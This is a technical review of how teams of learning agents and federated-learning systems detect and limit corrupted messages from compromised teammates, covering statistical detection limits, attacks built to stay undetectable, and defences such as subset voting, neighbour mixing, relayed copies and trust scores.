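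The attacker can respond by adding random noise to each corrupted message. With the right amount, the messages are no longer identical and are as far from the average as honest ones, but they still tend to deviate in the same direction. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that corrupted messages that deviate in random directions mostly cancel out, so a receiver can safely leave them in. To move the average, they have to deviate together, which raises the variance in that direction. If a share ε of the messages moves the average by δ, they add at least δ²/ε to the variance in that direction.

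In the example above, with a fifth of the senders corrupted, the average moves by 1.9σ, and the corrupted messages add about 18σ² to the variance in the direction of the shift, which would otherwise be about σ². The receiver doesn't need to know this direction in advance, because it can compute the direction in which the messages vary most. However, the survey's guarantee needs on the order of d/ε² messages, or 25,000 here. A team would have to pool messages from many rounds, and the spread of honest messages would have to stay the same throughout.

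The coordinates of honest messages are often correlated, which gives the receiver another check. Suppose two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both depend on the distance to an obstacle. A message that is 1σ high in one and 1σ low in the other looks ordinary in each, but the difference between the two is 4.5 standard deviations from its mean. If the attacker instead raises both by 1σ, their sum is only about one standard deviation above its mean. A shift that follows the honest correlations is therefore much harder to detect.

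In distributed learning, even a crude summary of each message can expose the attack. In *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) count how many coordinates of each gradient are positive, negative or zero. In many coordinates the standard deviation σ is larger than the average gradient, so subtracting even a small multiple of σ turns many positive values negative. Their method, SignGuard, groups the gradients by these counts, keeps the largest group and drops gradients of unusual length.

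In a test that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 50 workers, 10 of them corrupted, SignGuard kept 95% of the honest gradients and none of the shifted ones. The attack set z to 0.3, close to the 0.25 that the head-count formula allows. The model reached 92.9% accuracy with SignGuard, compared with 42.6% with MultiKrum and 93.2% with plain averaging and no attack. SignGuard was worse at filtering out gradients with every sign reversed, keeping 39% of them, because honest gradients in this network had about as many positive coordinates as negative ones.

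The sign of a number in a teammate's message may mean little, since position reports, for instance, can all be positive. A receiver could instead count how many of the message's numbers are above and below their usual values, though no one appears to have tested this on learned messages.

*FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) looks for colluders by comparing senders with each other. It builds a graph of how similar the senders' model updates are, then divides it to separate groups that are unusually consistent with one another and over time. Compared with other robust methods for federated learning, this improved model performance by 2.1% to 16.5% on average and by 17.6% to 69.5% in the worst case. If only one teammate is corrupted, there are no accomplices to compare it with, so the receiver has to examine that teammate's own history.

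### How many messages reveal a constant shift

Suppose a sender adds zσ to an otherwise honest number at every step, and the receiver knows the honest average μ and standard deviation σ. If the messages are independent and normally distributed, the average of n of them has a standard deviation of σ/√n. To accuse an honest sender only 1% of the time, the receiver should raise an alarm when this average is more than 2.326σ/√n above μ. To catch a corrupted sender 95% of the time, that threshold has to be at least 1.645σ/√n below the shifted average μ + zσ. Both conditions hold once

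$$z\sigma \ge (2.326+1.645)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{15.8}{z^2}.$$

A receiver needs 16 messages to detect a shift of 1σ and 155 to detect a shift of 0.32σ. The smaller shift is enough for a corrupted fifth of a large team to move the median as far as a group that size can.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) builds on the Neyman–Pearson theorem, by which the best test uses the ratio of the data's probability with an attack to its probability without one. If the messages are normally distributed with the same spread in both cases, this ratio depends only on their average. A test of that average therefore needs no more messages than any other test with the same error rates.

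The calculation assumes that the attacker's messages vary as much as honest ones. If a sender's messages are always exactly zσ above the average, a receiver can detect it much sooner from the lack of variation. The chance that five honest deviations all fall within 0.2σ of each other is about 1 in 11,000.

The receiver also needs fewer messages when the attacker shifts more coordinates. If the attacker shifts d independent coordinates by zσ each and the receiver knows the direction of the shift, the number of messages falls to 15.8/(dz²). If the receiver doesn't know the direction, it has to look for an unusually large average deviation in any direction. *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) gives a test that does this with on the order of √d/ε² samples, the best possible rate, where ε is now the length of the shift in units of σ. Here ε = z√d, so the number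 of messages is proportional to 1/√d instead of 1/d.

| Independent coordinates | z = 1, direction known | z = 1, direction unknown | z = 0.32, direction known | z = 0.32, direction unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 18 | 155 | 174 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 27 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Checking many coordinates together helps the receiver less when the coordinates are correlated. If every pair of 100 coordinates has a correlation of 0.5 and the attacker raises them all together by 0.32σ, the receiver needs 78 messages to detect the shift, compared with 2 if the coordinates were independent.

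### How long detection takes in a team

A receiver that tests nine teammates could falsely flag any of them, so it needs about 22/z² messages from each sender to keep the overall false-alarm rate near 1%.

The receiver may also have to estimate the honest average at each step from the other senders. If two of nine senders are corrupted and the receiver is testing one of them, the other eight include the second, which shifts their average by z/8. This shift and the noise in the average raise the number of messages the receiver needs by almost half.

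Successive messages are rarely independent, since a robot that is ahead of its team now will probably still be ahead a moment later. If each deviation has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily over later messages, a receiver learns about as much from 19 messages as from one independent message. It then needs about 300 messages to detect a shift of 1σ and about 2,900 to detect one of 0.32σ.

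Episodes in the grid team of Figura and colleagues last 20 steps. With independent messages, a receiver in such a team could detect a shift of 1σ within one episode, but would need eight episodes to detect 0.32σ, and the same teammate would have to stay corrupted throughout. Vehicles that exchange ten independent messages a second could detect the smaller shift in 16 seconds. With the correlation of 0.9, detection would take almost five minutes, which is much longer than a car spends at a junction.

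Lasting differences between honest senders, such as those between traffic lights on busy and quiet streets, are harder to handle because collecting more messages doesn't remove them. Suppose these differences are normally distributed and account for a share h of the honest variance. Even with unlimited messages, the receiver can achieve the same error rates only if z is at least 3.97√h. A shift of 1σ is therefore undetectable at these rates if lasting differences make up more than 6.3% of the variance, and a shift of 0.32σ is undetectable if they make up more than 0.65%.

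The receiver can avoid this problem if it can compare new messages with ones the same sender sent before the attack. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies CUSUM, a standard change-detection method, to a single agent. After each step, a detector scores how unusual the latest observations are. CUSUM keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The threshold is set on normal data so that only a chosen share of normal episodes triggers an alarm. The same method could work for teammates' messages, but it wouldn't help if the sender was corrupted from the start.

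### Messages that match the honest distribution exactly

At the limit, corrupted messages match honest ones in every respect that the receiver can observe, including how they vary over time and how they relate to other messages and to its own observations. Any test then flags honest and corrupted senders equally often, so one that catches 95% of corrupted senders also accuses 95% of honest ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure how near an attack comes to this limit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

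$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log\frac{P}{Q}\right],$$

where P is the distribution without an attack and Q the one with it. The divergence is zero only if the two are the same. For a constant shift of one normal coordinate it is z²/2 per message.

In distributed learning, copying an honest worker's gradient exactly does little harm if all workers draw data from the same source, because honest gradients are centred on the true gradient. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) tested an attack in which 5 of 25 workers copy one honest worker in every round. The table shows the accuracy of the trained classifier.

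| Aggregator | Workers' data alike (%) | Workers' data different (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 |

The attack did serious damage only when honest workers differed, because the robust rules then gave too much weight to the worker being copied. A receiver would easily notice exact copies of a long vector but couldn't tell from them which sender was the original, and an attacker could disguise the copies by adding a little noise.

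Teammates' run-time messages describe a situation that keeps changing, so a sender can lie about the present while using each message as often as an honest sender would. Suppose an honest traffic light reports a blocked road in 1% of steps. A corrupted one can report a clear road whenever the road is blocked, and send the same number of false warnings when it is clear. With two possible messages, if honest senders use the rarer one in a fraction p of steps, a liar can be wrong in up to 2p of all steps without changing how often it sends each message.

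The same trick works with numerical reports. A robot at 15 metres, in a team whose average position is 21, can report 27 metres, which is equally far from the average on the other side. If the robot's true positions over time are spread symmetrically around the average, its reports have the same distribution as honest ones. The errors average zero, so a long-run average doesn't expose the false reports, but the typical error in a single report is twice the honest standard deviation. Averaging over time, as momentum does in training, would remove most of this error, but a receiver that has to act at each step can't wait for the errors to cancel.

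The economics paper *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies such lies in more detail, using the example of a seller who rates used cars for a buyer. 30% of the cars are good and 70% are bad. The seller promises to pass all the good cars and three sevenths of the bad ones, so 60% pass and half of those are good, which is just enough for the buyer to accept them. If the buyer sees only the share that passes, the seller can fail every good car and pass bad ones instead. The share stays at 60%, but every car the buyer accepts is bad. With the paper's payoffs, the buyer's average result falls from 0 to −0.6 per car, while the seller's rises from 1.2 to 1.5 because the seller values the good cars it keeps.

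Whether a sender gains from such swaps depends on its goals. Lin and Liu prove that a sender has no reason to deviate exactly when it cannot raise its payoff by rearranging which actions follow which situations. A school that benefits more from placing good students than weak ones would lose by swapping their grades. A sender that wants the receiver to take one particular action as often as possible, regardless of the situation, gains nothing from swaps. But an attacker that wants to minimise the team's reward gains whenever the receiver's best action depends on the situation.

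*Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) studies a receiver that checks message frequencies over a long series of decisions. In one example, two states occur equally often. During a block of 2N steps, the receiver listens until the sender has announced either state more than N times, then ignores the sender for the rest of the block. A self-interested sender does best by telling the truth most of the time, because its interests partly agree with the receiver's. A hostile sender could swap the two announcements, pass the check almost as often as an honest sender, and mislead the receiver at nearly every step while it listens.

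### Undetectable interference in sequential decisions

Three studies work out how much harm an undetectable attacker can do to an agent that acts over many steps, but none covers teammates' messages.

Franzmeyer and colleagues let an attacker replace what a single agent observes. The attacker minimises the agent's return while keeping the divergence between the normal and attacked sequences of observations and actions below a limit ε. Their simplest example has a single decision and two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent's average return is 1 without an attack and 0 if the attacker always shows it the wrong state. Always showing the wrong state is detectable, because the rarer state then seems to occur twice as often as it should. To stay undetectable, the attacker misreports the rarer state every time and the more common state half the time. The agent is then wrong in two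 thirds of cases and its average return is 1/6, so the undetectable attack does five sixths as much damage as the detectable one.

In longer tasks, the attacker can invent a false starting state and simulate what would follow from the agent's actions, so that the agent observes a consistent but false world. In a team, honest teammates' messages about the real world would contradict the false observations, unless the attacker also controlled those messages.

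The researchers also trained attacks with a small, non-zero limit, ε, on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They tuned a CUSUM detector to give false alarms in 3% of normal episodes. It almost always caught existing attacks but rarely caught the new ones. Without a detector, the existing attacks did more damage than the new ones, but they did almost none when detection ended the attack. These results depend on that detector because the researchers adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity in each task. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks were about as likely to call the new attacks suspicious as normal behaviour, though that is too few people to rule out a modest difference.

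In *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker changes an agent's actions instead of its observations. A controller sends commands to an actuator, sees every state that follows, and learns the average reward only at the end. The paper proves that, given unlimited time, the controller will detect a fixed change of policy if and only if it alters the transition probabilities between states. For example, two actions may both lead to one state with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, but the first earns 5 points and the second earns 4. A corrupted actuator can always substitute the second for the first, lowering the reward by one point each time. A linear program finds the worst undetectable policy by minimising reward in each state while keeping the transition probabilities fixed.

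Over a limited time, the attacker can also risk small changes to the probabilities. Santi and colleagues prove that, for a known attack and a fixed limit on false alarms, the chance of missing it after n steps falls roughly as $2^{-nD}$, with

$$D = \sum_s \tau(s)\sum_{s'} T(s,s')\log_2\frac{T(s,s')}{T'(s,s')},$$

where τ(s) is the share of time normally spent in state s, and T and T′ are the normal and altered probabilities of moving from s to s′. Suppose a system with two states normally stays where it is with probability 0.8, and an attack lowers this to 0.7. Then D is about 0.037, and the chance of missing the attack eventually halves every 27 steps. Unlike the calculation for independent messages, this result allows each state to depend on the one before.

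Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker that first watches a system to learn how it behaves, then feeds the agent invented states. The agent has no model of the system, only learned estimates Q̂ of each action's value and V̂ of each state's. After each step from state s to s′ with action a and reward r, it computes

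$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat V(s').$$

Without an attack, d would average zero if the estimates were exact. The agent averages d separately for every state and action, and raises an alarm if any average exceeds (1 + γ)ε̄, where ε̄ is an upper limit on the errors in its estimates. In the long run, the agent is certain to detect the attack without false alarms if the attacker's errors about the system change every expected value by more than twice this threshold.

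To meet that condition, the agent's learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's, and the paper proves that no detector can do better than linear growth. Its simulations of a random walk over 11 positions, with 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, confirmed the linear relation. But the bound also contains the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 at the simulations' γ of 0.4 and would be about 30,000 at the more usual 0.95.

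The test can also miss impossible moves. In this random walk, the reward depends only on the distance from the centre, so positions 2 and −2 have the same value. If the attacker's invented walk jumped from −3 to 2 instead of −2, d wouldn't change, although the real system can't move that far in one step.

An intermittent attack is harder to detect. Rani and Franceschetti prove that if the attacker is active in a fraction ν of steps, the change in the average of d is multiplied by ν. Similarly, a teammate that shifts its messages by 1σ in a tenth of steps has an average shift of only 0.1σ. A receiver that tests this average needs about 1,600 messages instead of 16. About 160 of those will be shifted, so the attacker can send ten times as many shifted messages before being detected as it could by shifting every message.

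### Checking a message against the receiver's own view

A liar that sends honest-looking messages at the wrong moments can still contradict what the receiver sees. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, use such contradictions to find corrupted vehicles in shared perception. The receiver detects objects twice, once from its own features and once with a teammate's features added, and makes two comparisons:

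- It matches the two sets of detected objects. Large losses of confidence or changes of position count against the teammate.
- It passes the change in the combined features through a neural network trained to reproduce the changes that honest teammates cause. Large errors mean that the change is unusual.

For each comparison, the receiver calculates a p-value, roughly the share of honest examples with a result at least as extreme. At a nominal 5% error rate, it rejects the teammate if either p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%. On two datasets, average precision under attack came within 1.27% and 0.28% of that of a receiver given the identities of the corrupted teammates.

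The attacker in these tests tried to spoil object detection but did not try to pass the checks. The object comparison starts from what the receiver detects alone, so an invented object in the receiver's blind spot doesn't count against the sender. The other comparison might catch it. *CP-uniGuard* similarly compares the objects a vehicle detects alone with those it detects after combining messages.

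The detector in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán) monitors teammates' actions rather than their messages. During training, each agent learns to predict its teammates' actions from its own observations, and it scores how normal each teammate's actions are. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) extends this method to continuous actions. Neither detector would detect a teammate that acts normally and lies only in its messages, and both might even flag an honest agent that acts on the lie.

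A receiver can also use honest teammates' messages to detect a shift, because what teammates see is related. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained a network to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations, and used it to attack the team. A receiver could defend itself with similar predictions by testing how far each message is from its predicted value instead of from the team's average. If the predictions explained three quarters of the honest variance, the remaining standard deviation would be 0.5σ, and a constant shift of 0.32σ would take 39 independent messages to detect instead of 155. The predictions would help least with information that only one teammate has, such as a warning about a road that no one else can see.

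## Defences that limit what shifted messages can do

A receiver may need hundreds of messages to identify a teammate that shifts its messages slightly, and must keep acting in the meantime. Several defences therefore try to limit what a corrupted message can change, whether or not the receiver knows who sent it. Their guarantees depend on different assumptions about the attacker, and a shifted message can satisfy one defence's assumptions but violate another's.

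### Voting over small sets of messages

Ablated Message Ensemble, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, relies on the overlap between honest messages. If several teammates know roughly the same thing, most small groups of their messages should lead the receiver to the same action. The method has two phases:

1. In training, with no attacker present, each agent's policy sees its own history and k messages picked at random from the n it receives.
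2. At run time, the receiver applies this policy to every possible subset of k messages. If it chooses from a list of actions, it takes the one that most subsets suggest. If its actions are continuous, it takes the median suggestion in each coordinate.

A corrupted message can influence only the subsets that contain it. If f of the n messages are corrupted, the clean subsets are a majority when

$$\binom{n-f}{k} > \frac12\binom{n}{k}.$$

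Subsets of one message satisfy this condition whenever fewer than half of the messages are corrupted. Larger subsets give each vote more information, but more of them contain corrupted messages.

| Messages received | Corrupted | Largest k allowed | Subsets | Clean subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 56 | 35 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 15 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 29 | 3 | 5 | 118,755 | 65,780 |

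The receiver runs its policy once for each subset, so computation grows with the number of subsets. For large teams, Sun and colleagues suggest using a random sample of subsets, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. In the last row, the probability that most of the sampled subsets are clean is about 86% with 101 subsets and about 99.97% with 1,001.

When the receiver chooses from a list of actions, the guarantee requires another condition, which the receiver can check at every step. The winning action must get more votes than there are contaminated subsets, which ensures that at least one clean subset voted for it. With eight messages, two of them corrupted, and k = 2, 13 of the 28 pairs are contaminated, so the winner needs at least 14 votes. Sun and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold throughout, the return under attack is no lower than the lowest return the trained policy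 could get from random subsets without an attack.

This lowest return can be far below the usual one if honest messages point to different actions. Suppose a car has to choose between braking and driving on, and braking is right. Of the 15 clean pairs, 13 suggest braking and two suggest driving on. If the attacker sways all 13 contaminated pairs, driving on wins by 15 votes to 13. The guarantee still holds, because some honest messages did suggest driving on. A car that followed one random clean pair would make this mistake only 13% of the time, but a car that follows the vote makes it every time under this attack. The attack fails only if the clean pairs agree, or nearly agree, on braking.

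With more than two actions, the vote can fail its check. If the clean pairs split 6, 5 and 4 among three directions, the 13 contaminated pairs can win with a fourth direction that no clean pair suggested.

An attacker that stays within the honest spread may not be able to sway every contaminated pair, because 12 of the 13 also contain an honest message that dilutes the shift. The dilution is easiest to calculate for continuous actions. Suppose a fifth of the senders in a very large team are corrupted, honest position reports are normally distributed, and the policy heads for the average of the k positions it sees. The table shows how far the median suggestion moves.

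| Messages per subset | Corrupted reports at 1σ | Very large corrupted reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32σ | 0.32σ |
| 2 | 0.24σ | 0.55σ |
| 3 | 0.23σ | 1.15σ |

With one message per subset, the rule is the ordinary median. Larger subsets reduce the effect of hidden shifts but let extreme reports do more damage, so an attacker loses more of its potential effect by hiding than it would against the ordinary median. However, a trained network need not average its messages and might react much more strongly to one of them.

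For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues also bound the loss of return. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions within the honest range, and $\epsilon_P$ the largest difference in their next-state probabilities, added up over all states. The return under attack is then lower than the trained policy's normal return by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma},$$

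where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the return. In a deterministic task, two actions that take a robot to slightly different places have an $\epsilon_P$ of 2, the highest possible value. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is then at least 38 times $V_{\max}$, although no return can fall by more than twice $V_{\max}$. The bound is informative only if randomness in the environment largely hides the difference between the actions.

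The voting method did better in experiments than this bound would suggest. Sun and colleagues used pairs of messages in their nine-agent food game and ten-agent inventory game, and trained attackers to minimise the victim's reward. Agents without a defence sometimes did worse under attack than agents that didn't communicate. With the voting method, one or two corrupted messages hardly changed the reward. Three corrupted messages were more than the guarantee covers, but the method still did better than the alternatives. Adversarial training did no better than no defence, although it had almost eliminated the damage in the vehicle experiments of Tu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agents couldn't adapt because the false messages were so different from the true ones and could come from any of several senders.

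The method also worked with learned messages in a task where nine agents classify a handwritten digit together. When the false messages were random, it worked even with six of the eight messages corrupted. None of these tests required the attacker to stay within the honest spread. The guarantee covers any message, including shifted ones, but the tests don't show how much a hidden attacker could still do within its limits.

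Voting is least suitable when one teammate knows something the others don't. If one of eight honest messages contains a warning, only 7 of the 28 pairs include it, so the warning probably loses the vote. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* found this weakness in teams of five agents in 2023. Voting gave some protection, but the agents took much longer to finish their tasks when nobody was attacking. If one of a receiver's four messages is corrupted, each vote can use only one teammate's message.

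Sun and colleagues also use the votes to look for corrupted senders. The receiver measures how far the action it would choose from each message alone is from the median of those actions. In a test with two corrupted and six honest senders, the corrupted ones were further from the median on average over 20 episodes. Correctly excluding a corrupted sender allows larger subsets. With 29 messages and three corrupted senders, excluding one lets the subset size k rise from 5 to 8. But a shifted message that changes the action only a little would be close to the median, and an honest warning would be far from it.

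### Averaging neighbours before aggregating

Robust aggregators make larger errors when honest messages differ more, so another approach is to make the messages more alike first. In nearest-neighbour mixing, Allouah and colleagues replace each message with the average of the n − f messages closest to it, counting itself:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f}x_{i:j},$$

where $x_{i:j}$ is the j-th closest message to $x_i$. The receiver then applies a median, Krum or another robust rule to the mixed messages. The extra work grows with the square of the number of senders, as it does for Krum, so it is small for a team of ten.

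If the original rule has robustness coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues prove that the combination has a coefficient κ′ of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For 1,000 senders with 10 corrupted, this lowers the published bound for the median from 4.08 to 0.41, or from 2.0 to 0.64 standard deviations of the honest messages. As the corrupted share shrinks, the new bound falls towards zero at the same rate as the lower limit that applies to any rule.

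The formula gives no such improvement for a typical small team. With nine senders, two of them corrupted, mixing raises the median's bound from 7.84 to 20.2. Mixing improves the published bounds for the median and Krum only if fewer than about a tenth of the senders are corrupted. The bounds are upper limits, so the true worst case after mixing could be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that mixing helps a small team.

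The five queue reports show that the effect can go in either direction. The four honest reports are 6, 10, 11 and 13 cars, which average 10. The receiver allows for one corrupted sender, so it replaces each report with the average of its four nearest.

| False report | Median | Median after mixing | Krum | Krum after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 13 | 11 | 11.75 | 13 | 11.75 |

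When the false report is 100, each honest report's neighbours are the other three honest reports, so mixing turns all four into exactly 10. When the false report is 13, the honest reports of 10, 11 and 13 all have it as a neighbour instead of the honest 6. In this second case, mixing reduces Krum's error but increases the median's.

The image-classification results follow a similar pattern. In digit-recognition tests with 17 workers, 4 of them corrupted, Allouah and colleagues also compared mixing with bucketing, an earlier method that averages messages in random groups before aggregating. The table gives the highest accuracy in per cent.

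| Rule | A Little Is Enough, rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing | Worst of five attacks, rule alone | Worst of five, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 44.8 | 78.3 | 10.2 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 92.0 | 39.8 | 81.3 | 57.9 | 75.3 |
| Median | 68.7 | 55.9 | 80.5 | 19.5 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2 | 55.9 | 79.0 | 27.5 | 79.0 |

Mixing raised the worst result for every rule, which matters most to a receiver that can't predict the attack. Against A Little Is Enough alone, it kept Krum from failing but lowered the geometric median's accuracy by 11 points. Repeated runs often varied by 4 to 9 points, so chance may explain some of that drop and could certainly explain the trimmed mean's small gain.

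With mixing, all four rules ended between 78% and 81% against this attack, probably because a shifted vector with z below 1 is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other. Every group of 13 neighbours would then include all four corrupted vectors, and every mixed vector would shift by 4/13 of zσ, or about 0.31zσ. No rule applied afterwards could remove a shift that all the vectors share. This is still a large improvement for Krum, which might otherwise return the fully shifted vector.

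Whether mixing destroys useful information depends on what the receiver needs. If it needs only the team's average, mixing can help even when teammates see different things. Suppose four honest agents send −1, four send +1, and a corrupted one also sends +1. The median of all nine messages is 1, although the honest average is 0. After mixing, the −1s become 0 and the +1s become 0.25, so the median is 0.25.

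A value of 0.25 would be useless, however, if −1 meant a clear road and +1 a blocked one. Mixing also weakens rare warnings. If nine teammates send 0, one sends a warning of 10, and the receiver allows for two corrupted senders, the warning shrinks to 1.25 and the other messages stay at 0. A plain median would be 0 with or without mixing, but a receiver that uses attention to pick out important messages would lose most of the warning. Each mixed message is an average of more than half of the team's messages, so it keeps little of any one teammate's view. Allouah and colleagues designed the method for gradients, where the goal is to find the average.

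### Comparing copies of the same message

Honest messages from different teammates differ, but copies of one teammate's message should be identical. Lee and Panagou use this fact to protect agents that exchange parameters during training. Their method, FRAC-MARL, adds a second round of communication:

1. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours.
2. Each agent forwards the parameters it has just received, labelled with the original sender.
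3. For each teammate, the receiver collects the copies that arrived by different routes, at most one from each neighbour, and finds the most common version.
4. It accepts this version if at least r − F copies match, where r is the number of routes that the network must provide and F the most messages an attacker can alter anywhere in the network in one time step.
5. It averages the accepted parameters with its own.

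The method needs r to be greater than 2F. If F = 1 and r = 3, the receiver gets at least three copies of a teammate's parameters and needs two that match. If an attacker alters one copy, the true copies still match each other and the false one has no match. This holds even for a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation, which would pass any median or trimmed mean. If the attacker altered two copies in the same way, the receiver would accept the false version, so the method depends on the limit on F.

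The routes between two agents are their direct link, if they have one, and the neighbours they share. Every pair must have either at least r routes or at most r − 2F − 1. Pairs in the second group can never collect enough matching copies, even with the attacker's help. As a result, if agent A accepts agent B's parameters, B also accepts A's. A trimmed mean doesn't ensure this symmetry, and the asymmetry biases learning even apart from the effect of the corrupted values. The pairs with at least r routes must also link the whole team.

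Lee and Panagou prove that, with both sources of bias gone, the agents' value and reward estimates converge to the same limits as without an attack, and their policies reach a stable point of the attack-free learning process. The proof assumes linear estimates and the usual conditions on step sizes. It doesn't require the attacker's behaviour to converge, unlike the proof for the projection method of Figura and colleagues.

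A network can meet the condition if r agents are each linked to every other agent. For ten agents, this takes 24 of the 45 possible links when F = 1 and 35 when F = 2. Relaying also requires many messages. An agent with nine neighbours sends nine in the first round and may forward up to 81 in the second. A companion paper on a simpler learning method, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), leaves reducing this traffic to future work. In that paper's setting, the attacker may alter messages in both directions on F links in each round, so the receiver needs 3F + 1 matching copies, or four when F = 1.

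This method kept the full reward when ten agents learned to form a circle under attack. The researchers trained each team five times, for 10,000 episodes of 35 steps, and rearranged the network every 20 episodes. The agents used small neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

All of this depends on honest senders. If a corrupted teammate sends the same shifted parameters to everyone, its neighbours forward identical copies and every receiver accepts them. It can even send extreme values, because step 5 is a plain average with no trimming. In a team of ten, each accepted teammate has a weight of one tenth, so a corrupted agent that adds 100 to a parameter raises that parameter by 10 for everyone else. The comparison does stop a corrupted teammate from sending different parameters to different neighbours, because the copies would then disagree.

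Lee and Panagou let the attacker corrupt only the channels, because exact learning is generally impossible when the agents themselves may be corrupted. A team could limit the influence of lying agents by applying a trimmed mean to the accepted messages, but this would bring back the bias from trimming. It could also compare copies of run-time messages, if each sender gives all its teammates the same message and there is time for a second round of communication before each action.

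### Weighing messages against the receiver's own view

A corrupted sender can make every copy of its message agree, but it can't control what the receiver sees for itself. *Active Defense* uses the receiver's own view to decide how much each message should count. In its method, ADMAC, the receiver gives every possible action a score, which is the sum of a base score from its own history and a contribution from each message:

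$$v_i = b(h_i) + \sum_{j\ne i} w_j\, g(o_i, m_j).$$

Here $h_i$ is a summary of the receiver's history, $o_i$ its current observation, and $m_j$ the message from teammate j. The functions b and g are neural networks that output one score per action, and the weight $w_j$ lies between 0 and 1. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a car's base scores are 1.0 for braking and 0.5 for driving on, and a false message adds 1.0 to driving on. The message raises the probability of driving on from 38% to 62% with a weight of 1, but only to 43% with a weight of 0.2.

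Another network, the reliability estimator, sets the weights. The researchers train it after the policy, on about 300,000 examples that include true messages, random ones and ones optimised to mislead the agent. They label a message reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely take without an attack. The label measures whether a message is useful, so an honest message can count as unreliable.

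The tests used three tasks with five agents each: collecting food, finding prey on a 10-by-10 grid, and helping each other reach treasures. The attacker altered each message with a set probability, by adding noise, picking the most harmful of ten random messages, or following the network's gradients. ADMAC finished the tasks fastest overall, ahead of subset voting and adversarial training. It withstood attacks even better when a perfect estimator replaced the trained one, so errors in judging messages account for part of the remaining damage.

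These results are from 2023, and the attacks didn't have to stay within the honest spread. The estimator should have more trouble with a shifted message, which can closely resemble an honest one. In the six-robot example, the corrupted robot reports 27.8 metres while standing at 15. A receiver that can see it has good reason to give the report a low weight, but one that can't see it has little evidence to judge the report by. The researchers acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when messages carry information that only the sender has, and that robustness then declines. Low weights also don't limit the combined effect of several messages, since their contributions add up.

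### Trust that depends on past behaviour

A receiver can also use a sender's record. *Degeneracy-Aware Resilient Resource Allocation in Cell-Free Cache-Aided MU-MIMO Networks* (Ghosh, Dey and Marchetti, 2026) combines a trimmed mean with trust scores in a wireless network where many antennas and users coordinate without a central controller. After trimming, the receiver weights each remaining value by its sender's trust score.

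Every sender starts with a trust of 1. In each round, its neighbours vote on whether its report is consistent with their own estimates. If $\mu_j(t)$ is the share of votes in favour of sender j, weighted by the voters' own trust, then

$$\tau_j(t+1) = (1-\eta)\,\tau_j(t)+\eta\,\mu_j(t),$$

with η between 0.1 and 0.3. At η = 0.2, a sender that fails every vote falls to a trust of 0.11 after ten rounds. Weighting the votes by trust makes it harder for corrupted senders to vouch for one another, provided that most neighbours of every honest agent are honest.

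Ghosh and colleagues describe the two parts as complementary because trimming removes large deviations and trust catches small, persistent ones. But a neighbour votes against a report only if it is more than three standard deviations from the neighbour's estimate, which keeps false accusations below 0.3%. The table shows how much trust a sender would keep on average if its reports differed from these estimates by normally distributed noise plus a constant shift.

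| Constant shift | Votes against | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.997 |
| 0.32σ | 0.4% | 0.996 |
| 1σ | 2.3% | 0.977 |
| 2σ | 16% | 0.84 |
| 3σ | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5σ | 98% | 0.02 |

A sender that shifts its reports by 1σ would therefore keep almost all of its influence. Trust would catch shifts of several standard deviations that survived trimming, but not shifts within the honest spread. Lowering the tolerance to 1σ wouldn't help much, because honest senders would then fail 32% of the votes and a sender with a 1σ shift would fail 52%, so its trust would still be about 70% of an honest sender's.

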